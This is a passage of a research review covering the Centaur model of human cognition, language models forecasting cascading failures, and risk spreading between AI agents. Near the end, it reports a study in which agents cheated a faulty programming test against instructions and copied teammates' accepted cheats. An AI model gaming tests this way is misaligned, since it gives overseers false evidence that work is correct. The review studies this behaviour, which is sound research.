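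The first threshold results from competition between the circuits. Whichever predicts better early in training gains influence over the output, and the other then learns more slowly. When the researchers slowed the growth of the inferring circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped the network to memorise by labelling which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose tenfold. The second threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store. The researchers estimated it from how much longer the switch to memorising took as the number of chains grew.

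Both numbers are for these small networks and are little guide to where the thresholds lie for a large language model. In the middle range, a network that handles new chains well can also lose that ability with further training, even as its predictions on the training chains improve. This loss would show up in a test on new chains but not in the training score.

Inferring a chain in this way also falls short of building a map. Predicting the word after "plane" requires only its neighbours, which a model can find by counting the words that follow it. To find the word two steps down, a model has to combine several of these links and keep track of direction, and these networks' training did not reward that.

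## Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices

Researchers know the rules that generate the data for maps, board games and orbits, but nobody has such rules for human behaviour, so it is harder to judge what a model of people has learned. The best-known such model is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the first "foundation model of human cognition", meaning a single model that predicts behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), dropped the word "first". Critics argue that Centaur learned habits of responding instead of the tasks, and that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think.

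### Ten million choices in words

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers rewrote each person's session as a text that begins with the instructions, then describes every trial and the key the person pressed. In one experiment, the person chooses between an 80 per cent chance of 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points.

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 with LoRA at rank 8. This increased the number of weights by 0.15 per cent, and one pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. Training penalised only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the transcript.

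The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score, the negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The percentages below convert each score back into a typical probability.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
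|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

The specialist models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of experiment, such as those on risky choice. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments compared. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions predicted people's choices no better than the original Llama, so Centaur's improvement came from the human data, not from fine-tuning in general.

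### The case for generalisation

The last three rows of the table are the paper's main evidence that Centaur learned more than the habits of particular experiments. The new cover story is for the "two-step task". In the training version, people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. The test version is about magic carpets, which never appeared in the training data.

The new structure was a game called Maggie's farm, in which people choose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. Psych-101 had no games of this type with exactly three options. The specialist model did little better than guessing, which would give each option a probability of 33 per cent, while Centaur predicted people's choices as well as it did in familiar experiments. A model that had memorised a pattern of responses for each experiment would have had no pattern to apply to this game.

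Centaur also behaved much like people when it generated whole sessions by itself. In a two-option reward game, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, and others plan using what they know about where each spaceship goes. Centaur's simulated sessions included both strategies and mixtures of them.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Ordinary fine-tuning for instruction-following or reasoning made language models slightly worse at predicting people's behavior.

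These results make pure memorisation very unlikely. They are less informative about what Centaur transfers, because some habits work in many tasks. Someone who repeats a choice that was just rewarded will do so with two, three or ten options, and Psych-101 contained games with two options and with more than three. In one of six further experiments, on long sequences of decisions, Centaur's advantage over Llama was not statistically significant.

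Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, show that a good score on familiar experiments is weak evidence of a good score on new ones. They fine-tuned fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion weights on Psych-101. On new people in familiar experiments, the eight models they could compare most fairly scored between 0.509 and 0.537, so size hardly mattered. On 18 new experiments, the same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest did best. All fourteen beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned when tested on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones.

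### Taking the instructions away

If Centaur infers what a task requires, removing the task description should hurt its predictions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialist models even when the prompt didn't include the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

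A check in the original study supports this. In two experiments, Centaur lost its advantage over the specialist models when it had to predict each answer without seeing the person's earlier ones. It's reasonable to use earlier choices, since they show whether a person is cautious or impatient, for example. But a model that uses them can score well without understanding the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and replaced the instructions with misleading ones. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had the largest advantage and changed the prompt in three ways:

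| Prompt | What remained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Descriptions of the trials, with choices and rewards | Better than the specialist models on all four tasks |
| Misleading instructions | The same, after an order always to output "J" | Better than the specialist models on all four tasks |
| Choices only | The sequence of keys pressed | Better than the specialist models on two of four tasks |

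A model that followed the misleading instruction would have answered "J" every time and predicted people's choices poorly. Centaur still predicted their usual choices, though less accurately than with the original prompt. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Even without the instructions, the trial descriptions reveal a lot about the task. In one of the four tasks, they state how many points a rejected tree would have earned, so any reader could work out the aim of the game. The misleading instruction has a different problem.

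### A gamble with reversed instructions

Suppose lotteries N and U each pay 10 points, N with an 80 per cent chance and U with a 20 per cent chance. The usual instructions are to earn as many points as possible, so almost everyone chooses N. If the instructions are reversed, so that the goal is to finish with as few points as possible, anyone who follows them chooses U.

Of two hypothetical models, one follows the instructions and the other has only learned that people choose the better lottery. Each gives its most likely answer a probability of 90 per cent.

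| Instructions | Sensible choice | Instruction-follower's probability for N | Habitual model's probability for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many points as possible | N | 90% | 90% |
| None | Probably N | 90% | 90% |
| As few points as possible | U | 10% | 90% |

When the instructions are removed, both models predict N because people usually want points, so this test cannot distinguish them. Reversing the instructions can separate the models. If a person chooses U after reading the reversed instructions, the first model scores 0.11 and the second scores 2.30, which is far worse than guessing.

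However, Liu and Ding put their misleading instruction in front of transcripts from people who had never seen it. In the example, this would be like adding the reversed instructions to a session in which someone had already chosen N ten times. A model that understood the instructions perfectly and had to predict this person's next choice should conclude that the person was ignoring them and predict N again. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, so its failure to switch to "J" is compatible with either explanation. A fair test would compare its predictions with the choices of new participants who received the reversed instructions, or look only at the first choice, before the transcript reveals any habit.

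There is still good reason to suspect that Centaur makes little use of the instructions. The Sokoban models described earlier did not use the names of the moves in the prompt because those names had never changed during training. In Psych-101, the instructions are much the same for every participant in an experiment, and the trial descriptions are usually enough to identify the experiment. Training therefore does little to make a model use the instructions.

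Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these tests. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told the site that testing four tasks did not refute the wider programme but was enough "to shift the burden of proof".

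### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet ran a much broader version of the removal test, on 27 experiments and eight of their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − NLL after the change) / (ln k − NLL before it),

where k is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. For example, if a model's score on a two-option task worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and R is 0.84.

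| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with stimuli and rewards replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But replacing the details of each trial with phrases such as "some points" eliminated it, even though the person's choices remained. Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone cannot account for the models' accuracy. Xie and Zhu's result from choice history holds for the two sequential tasks they used, but not on average across tasks.

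The drop probably exaggerates the effect of the missing details. A negative R means that a model did worse than guessing, so it was making confident wrong predictions rather than just lacking information. The models had never trained on such vague transcripts, and the strange wording may have misled them. Fine-tuning a model on the vague transcripts would show how much the missing details matter by themselves.

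A second test shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people pick the odd one out from three objects, and the order of the trials carries no information. Shuffling hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, people choose between a sooner and a later payment, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling changed these predictions considerably. We would expect this from models that had learned how each experiment works, but the test included only one experiment of each kind.

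### Digits, reaction times and human limits

Researchers can also test what Centaur has learned by making familiar tasks too hard for people. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Centaur had predicted people's performance on such a memory test better than a specialist model, but when Bowers (2025) gave it longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It also gave accurate answers in a reaction-time task when told to respond within a millisecond, which no human could do.

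Copying a list is easy for a transformer, as the induction circuits in the previous section show. Fine-tuning trained Centaur to match what people do with lists of ordinary length, but evidently not to reproduce the limits of human memory. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that the original study lacked severe tests of this kind, in which a model without human constraints would fail. These results are stronger evidence against a human-like mechanism than the instruction tests are, because we know how people would have behaved.

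Centaur does capture something about response times within the normal range. People usually respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty was a better predictor of nearly 4 million response times than the uncertainty of Llama or the specialist models. A model can fit this relationship without being subject to whatever slows people down.

### The match with brain data

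Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted brain activity from the model's activations before each choice and after each reward. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared, and much better than the variables of a specialist model.

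In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 sentences in a scanner. Fine-tuning improved the model's correlation with their brain activity by only 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and not significantly in any single layer. The test was mainly meant to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the match with brain activity on an unrelated task, and it had not.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such a match may reflect the task rather than a shared mechanism. The brain and the model both respond to the same rewards and have information about the next choice. In the original results, for example, Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Any model that predicts button presses well should do well there,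 however it makes its predictions.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested language models that were not fine-tuned on the two-step task but were given documents about how it works. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and models without such fine-tuning also matched the brain data closely. This weakens the claim that Centaur's fit reveals something special about human thought, although the comparison covers only one task. It does not show that Centaur ignores the task's structure. Some models that were told the structure did well, so knowing it may help a model predict choices.

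Their framework, LAPITHS, scores a system on its performance, its generality, and how closely its internal structure resembles the human mind. The researchers call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer a human-like mechanism from human-like answers. They also find Centaur's accuracy unsurprising, because it was trained to match human responses and the dataset may contain regularities that make this easy. That explains Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments better than it explains the results on new ones.

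### Prediction without explanation

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, October 2025) made a more basic objection. A theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Centaur proposes no mechanisms, and the same training would probably have fitted data from imaginary people whose memories improved with time. Orr and colleagues therefore see it as a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

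The *Nature* paper reports that, in a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human players with 64 per cent accuracy but artificial players with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur acquired human tendencies from its data, but it does not answer the objection that different data would have given it different tendencies just as easily.

Centaur's developers argue more convincingly that a model that predicts choices without explaining them can still help people find explanations. They showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The developers turned this explanation into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well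 and the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula's score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The new formula is simple enough to read and test. Centaur's better fit had shown that the first formula was missing something predictable, though Centaur did not supply the explanation. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour a theory could predict.

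The critics also dispute that Centaur is general. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) imagine a demon that can describe any task exactly, including the procedure used to carry it out. Centaur's procedure is always to read the beginning of a text and predict the next token. The demon would find no difference between any two of the 160 experiments, so the critics conclude that Centaur performs only one task, finishing a story about a person in an experiment.

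Whether this is convincing depends on how finely we describe the procedure. The small transformers trained on Markov chains also only predicted the next token, yet they contained separate circuits for recognising a familiar chain and for inferring a new one. Centaur, too, may use different internal procedures for memory tests and gambles. Nobody has shown that it does, but the demon's description is too coarse to rule it out.

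In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026), two of Centaur's creators, describe Centaur as a black box and offer an alternative called CORE. CORE partly meets the demand for mechanisms by combining established ideas from psychology, such as memories that fade and learning from prediction errors, in a network with about a hundred-thousandth as many weights as Centaur. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. In simulations, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original experiments.

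The comparison may favour CORE, which was trained on experiments from the larger Psych-201, whereas the published Centaur was trained on Psych-101. CORE's success also bears on the dispute over instructions. CORE learned English only from the transcripts, so a model can evidently predict people well in familiar experiments without the broad understanding of language that Llama gained in pre-training. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also failed to reproduce a finding that clearer instructions lead people to plan more. Binz and Schulz tested it on new sessions of experiments it had been trained on, so we don't know whether it could match Centaur on a task that neither had seen.

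## Predicting how risks spread through connected systems

The dispute over Centaur is partly about whether a model that predicts people's behavior well in familiar experiments would still do so if the instructions changed. A similar question arises when people use language models to forecast cascades, in which one failure or event makes others more likely in connected parts of a system. People often want these forecasts because they are considering a change to the system, such as closing schools or finding a second supplier, so the forecasts have to hold under conditions that may not appear in the model's training data.

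### How failures spread

*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power cut that disrupts water treatment, health care, transport and communications, with each disruption delaying recovery from the others. Disruptions can also cross borders. *Updating Mental Models of Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a freeze crippled the Texas power grid in February 2021, taking four semiconductor factories offline and worsening a worldwide chip shortage. It also describes the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit makers of hard drives and eventually affected car manufacturers in other countries.

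Supply cascades often reach firms that have no direct dealings with the one that failed first. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) models the car industry in 5,000 runs, each beginning with the loss of 100 firms. The longest chain of failures in a run typically had four links, and 61 per cent of the later failures were at firms that were not direct customers of the first 100. Cascades sped up when they reached a hub, because a hub has many customers.

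Diseases spread through contact between people, and financial trouble can spread between institutions through loans and similar links. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) points out that one shock can also hit many institutions at once because they hold similar positions. The resulting failures may look like a chain even though none of them caused another.

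### Why past events are a poor guide

The worst cascades are rare, so a short record may not contain one. In the car-industry simulation, the longest chain in any run had eleven links, nearly three times the typical length. Records are also incomplete. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that firms keep their supplier relationships confidential, so nobody sees the whole network.

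People also change the network, often in response to the last disaster, by switching suppliers, building on new land or staying at home during an epidemic. The US flood insurance programme still relies on historical floodplain maps, which underestimate future risks as the climate changes. Logan and colleagues therefore want risk assessments to cover how an intervention might change the system, because a repair in one place can create a weakness in another.

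### A chain of three firms

Suppose that firm A makes chips, firm B uses them to make brake controllers, and firm C puts the controllers in cars. When A fails, B has an 80 per cent chance of failing. When B fails, C has a 75 per cent chance of failing, and C never fails otherwise. C therefore fails in 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.75) of the cases where A fails.

A model of the pattern learns from past events that C fails in 60 per cent of them, while a model of the structure learns the probabilities of the two links and multiplies them to get the same number. Because their forecasts agree, testing them on more events of the same kind would not distinguish them.

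Now B builds up a stock of chips, which cuts its chance of failing to 0.2. The model of the structure changes one number and correctly forecasts 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.75), while the model of the pattern still forecasts 60 per cent.

However, past records may not be enough to find the right structure. In this example, B and C both fail in 60 per cent of events, B fails alone in 20 per cent, and both survive in 20 per cent. The record would be the same in a network where C buys chips directly from A and fails in 60 per cent of events, B always closes when C stops ordering, and B fails for lack of chips in half of the remaining events. In that network, protecting B would not make C any less likely to fail.

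| Forecast for C | Before B is protected | After B is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the pattern | 60% | 60% |
| Structure in which B's failure stops C | 60% | 15% |
| Structure in which C's failure stops B | 60% | 60% |

A forecaster who assumed the wrong structure would do worse here than one who had learned only the pattern. Choosing between the structures requires other evidence, such as the order in which the firms failed, a list of who supplies whom, or the result of an earlier intervention.

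### Small errors in the rate of spread

Even with the right structure, small errors in the numbers can have large effects. Suppose that each failure directly causes R more on average. One initial failure then causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

An R of 0.8 gives 5 failures and an R of 0.9 gives 10, so an error of 0.1 in R doubles the forecast. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until nothing is left for it to affect.

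The ordinary cases provide little evidence about which value is right. In the table, the number of failures each one causes is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

| R | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |

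Between the first row and the last, the expected total quadruples, but the share of cascades that stop immediately falls by only six percentage points. Most of the difference comes from a few very large cascades. If R is 0.9, the average size of 25 past cascades has a standard error of 6, so that average could easily be 5 when the expected total is 10. The formula also assumes that R stays the same throughout a cascade, which is wrong if failures reach a hub.

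### Disease forecasts with fine-tuned models

Most of the evidence on how language models predict spread comes from disease forecasting. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to predict whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state would rise or fall. For each state and week, their system, PandemicLLM, received a description of about 300 words covering the state's population, health care, recent admissions, vaccinations, policies and virus variants. It then chose one of five answers, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase".

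The researchers trained the models on data up to September 2022 and tested them on the next 16 weeks. The models' one-week forecasts were right 55 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on model size, compared with 47 per cent for a simple rule based on the latest trends. Their three-week forecasts were right 45 to 49 per cent of the time. When the BQ.1 variant became dominant during the test period, adding a text description of it reduced the error of the 13-billion-weight model by 28 per cent.

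Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, extended the test to 19 months. The review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) takes the system's performance over long periods without retraining as a sign that it is robust and adaptable. But all 50 states appeared in both training and testing, and none of the inputs described travel between them. The tests covered new dates and, as the pandemic went on, a changing virus, but they did not include changes to a known network.

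Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in a successor study, *EpiEvolve*. They trained a PandemicLLM-style model on data up to May 2021 and tested it on the next 81 weeks, during which five variants or groups of variants dominated in turn. They compared this fixed model with one that was fine-tuned further during the test period, and with the EpiEvolve method, which adds notes on past errors to the prompt without changing the weights.

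| | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | Weeks to recover after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 58.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 5 |
| Further fine-tuning | 58.7% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 5 |
| EpiEvolve | 62.4% | 75.1% | 68.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 2 |

The fixed model's accuracy fell sharply when BA.5 arrived, even though its prompt described the new variant. The model in the original study performed better with BQ.1, perhaps because its training data ran until shortly before BQ.1 emerged and included BA.5. A text description of a new variant may help mainly when the variant resembles those in the training data.

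EpiEvolve's notes helped, but the published example describes a pattern. It predicts a moderate increase if a new variant is emerging, admissions have been stable for at least two of the past five weeks, and less than 75 per cent of people are vaccinated. This rule had been right 71 per cent of the time, and it could be useful without representing how infection passes from person to person.

*T-LLM* (2026) goes further by training a model on influenza and testing it on COVID-19, or the reverse. This changes the disease but, again, doesn't change a known network of contacts.

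### Forecasts that combine language models with epidemic models

A lockdown removes contacts from the network through which a disease spreads. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li et al., 2026) uses a language model to predict which contacts would remain. Its system, GABLE, starts with diaries in which French people recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. The language model is given each diary along with the current restrictions and infection levels, and predicts which meetings would still take place. A conventional epidemic model then calculates the spread.

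Before the pandemic, people averaged 12.7 contacts a day. Three language models predicted that this would fall to between 3.2 and 3.7 during the first lockdown, close to the 3.4 estimated from mobility data. In forecasts of hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, GABLE's error score averaged 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with contacts held at their latest estimated level.

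GABLE's largest errors came just before France's second lockdown, when the forecasts kept the existing restrictions in place. When restrictions tightened during a forecast, the predicted number of contacts in the fourth week was 50 per cent higher than in GABLE's own later reconstruction. When the researchers supplied the actual future restrictions, the average error in admissions was 2.8 per cent at one week and 21.7 per cent at four.

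The study also shows that a model with the wrong contact network can still closely match total admissions. The researchers ran the epidemic model with pre-pandemic contacts and adjusted the overall transmission rate to fit total admissions. The total was only 2 per cent too high, but admissions were 24 per cent too high for adults and 10 per cent too low for people aged 65 or over. A policy that protected one age group could therefore look better or worse than it was.

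This study comes closest of these to a test on a changed network, but the language model only predicted how people's contacts would change. Equations written by researchers were then used to calculate the consequences. Nobody measured the actual contacts week by week, so the researchers could check the predictions only indirectly. They also used GABLE to estimate what would have happened if France had kept its late-October restrictions instead of locking down. It predicted 46 per cent more admissions over four weeks, which can't be checked against observations because France did lock down.

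A simulator avoids this problem because researchers can run it again with a different policy. In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes restrictions and a separate neural network, which includes the connections between US states, predicts their effects. The researchers then tried the proposed policies in the simulator that had generated the training data. Hospital admissions were 25.5 per cent lower than under a reference policy, compared with the 22.0 per cent the network had predicted. This is good evidence for the network's predictions, but it does not show that the language model could have made them.

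EpiWorld's language model also collects written lessons from simulated outbreaks, but these did not always transfer to other outbreaks. Lessons from the Omicron wave, when extra restrictions achieved little, made outcomes 12.1 per cent worse in a simulated first wave, when almost everyone was still susceptible.

Language models can also help researchers build an explicit structure. *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026) examines epidemic models written by language models. Stronger social distancing lowered the peak of the simulated epidemic, as expected, but the true effect in the city being modelled is unknown. In *SL-BiLEM* (2026), the language model has a smaller role. It extracts policy changes from text for a structured epidemic model. The epidemic model's performance worsened by 53 per cent out of distribution, compared with 1,142 per cent for neural networks.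 This supports using an explicit structure when conditions change, although the researchers supplied that structure, not the language model.

### Power grids, supply chains and causal questions

There is less evidence for infrastructure and supply chains. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) compares ways of predicting how severe a power failure will become. Some give a language model no information about the grid's layout, some give it a summary or an explicit description, and one combines it with a graph neural network. This comparison can show whether information about the layout helps the model. To test whether the model has learned how the layout affects failures, researchers would also need to remove a power line after training and check whether the forecast changes correctly.

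*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) evaluates both a language model's forecasts and its written reasoning. However, the reasoning score is based on whether certain kinds of argument appear, not whether they are correct. A model could score well by discussing causes and probabilities while being wrong about who depends on whom.

*DACRI* (2026) includes a benchmark with better reference answers for this purpose. For each disruption in its artificial supply networks, it gives the outcome with and without an intervention, so forecasts of the intervention's effect can be checked. However, the links stay fixed within each episode, and the study is about a method for ranking interventions rather than whether a language model has learned the network.

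Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, put causal questions directly to four leading language models, giving them descriptions of correlations that were too weak to support a causal claim. The models pointed this out in 92 to 100 per cent of trials when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical business advice on the same evidence. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to between 71 and 100 per cent.

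These models could recognise the problem but often did not mention it when asked what to do. In the three-firm example, such a model might recommend protecting B because B and C usually fail together, without checking which failure causes the other. Okumura's experiment had no network and no outcome to predict, so it measured caution rather than forecast accuracy. Earlier benchmarks such as CLadder (2023) tested predictions about interventions, but their prompts included the causal links and probabilities, so a model can pass without having learned any links from data.

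None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, adapts a language model to events from a known network, changes a link, and compares the new forecast with the true result. The nearest evidence comes from simpler settings, such as the taxi routes in Manhattan, where forced detours revealed flaws in models that had predicted almost perfectly.

### Correlated decisions in a simulated market

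Failures can also spread through AI systems. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use "cross-system cascade risk" to mean the possibility that a local failure involving AI spreads to other infrastructure. They warn that maps of physical connections may miss some of these routes. For example, two power companies with no shared cables may still make the same mistake if they use the same model or the same faulty data.

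Ross and colleagues studied shared mistakes in financial trading. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios and measured how each model's trades depended on the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then examined what this gap did not explain. If these leftover parts of the trades have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of their average across N traders is

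(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would not average out. Ten independent traders would have a variance of about 0.002, while ten with this correlation would have about 0.011.

The leftovers were more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. The researchers conclude that using models from several companies may give less protection than it seems to. But the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, so the pairs were not independent. A leftover can also include a sensible reaction to a price trend, so it is not always an error. And weaker models' leftovers may have been less correlated because those models behaved more randomly.

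In a separate simulation, the researchers mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information about the asset's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then showed every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. Adding more models then moved the price further from the true value. In a market of only language models, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

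A forecaster trained only on the markets with accurate information would learn that more AI traders make prices more accurate. That pattern reverses when the shared information is false. To predict the reversal, the forecaster would need to represent that the traders all depend on one source.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the claim that better models create riskier markets. All the traders in each market used the same model, so they would have shared many errors whatever their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction least often under the false commentary (42 per cent of cases, compared with 54 and 68 per cent for the others), but three models are too few to establish a trend.

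### Errors that pass between agents

When AI agents work together, one agent's mistake can become part of another's input. The second agent may adopt the mistake or correct it. It may also reject a correct answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the closest earlier method assumed a higher risk of error in one agent could never lower the estimated risk in the next.

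Their method learns two effects for each exchange, one for when the sender is right (δ₀) and one for when it is wrong (δ₁). It weights them by r, the estimated chance that the sender is wrong:

log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁,

where b reflects the receiver's own uncertainty. Suppose that b = −1, which alone would mean a 27 per cent chance of error, and that the receiver has copied the sender, with δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 2. If the sender has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the receiver's chance is 15 per cent. If the sender's chance is 60 per cent, the receiver's rises to 45 per cent. Had the receiver challenged the sender's answer instead, δ₁ could be negative.

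The researchers tested teams of four agents in three layouts. They measured how often the method gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. The method beat an established baseline by about 0.05 on average. In teams whose agents worked one after another, tracking risk over several steps added about 0.03. The advantage was less consistent with the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion weights: the baseline did better in nine of 18 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions.

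The method can estimate the risk only after the receiver has answered, so it can flag a result for checking but cannot forecast a cascade. The researchers treated each combination of layout, questions and model size as a separate setting, so the scores don't show whether effects learned in one layout would still hold if the team were rearranged.

### Cheating in networks of agents

Bad behaviour, like mistakes, can spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some models resisted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty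 test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid set up one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for agents without one.

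Copying may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 per cent. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test made 14 per cent of agents cheat, so neighbours may sometimes have cheated for the same reason. But Vaid also changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same, and those experiments show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. A forecaster that had learned the pattern from networks without warnings would have predicted more than twice the true figure. Rejecting the cheats was less effective. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it.

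Vaid also varied how the agents were connected. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents when the links were random and 26 per cent when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, although the experiment was too small to establish this difference. The agents were part of the network and did not forecast anything, but researchers could use these networks to test a forecaster because the links are known, as are the outcomes under more than one condition. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the test would need to include tasks where cheating does not spread.

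### When a pattern is enough

A forecaster does not always need the structure. In the three-firm example, 60 per cent remains the right answer as long as nobody changes B or the links around it. A count from past events may be more accurate than a structural model. If a forecaster estimates the two links from separate sources and overestimates each by 10 per cent, the forecast for C becomes 0.88 × 0.825, or about 73 per cent instead of 60.

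The same is true of short-term disease forecasts. One week ahead, a standard statistical method that used only past admissions had an error score of 781, almost the same as GABLE's 782. GABLE was more accurate at two weeks and beyond, when changes in behaviour had more time to affect admissions.

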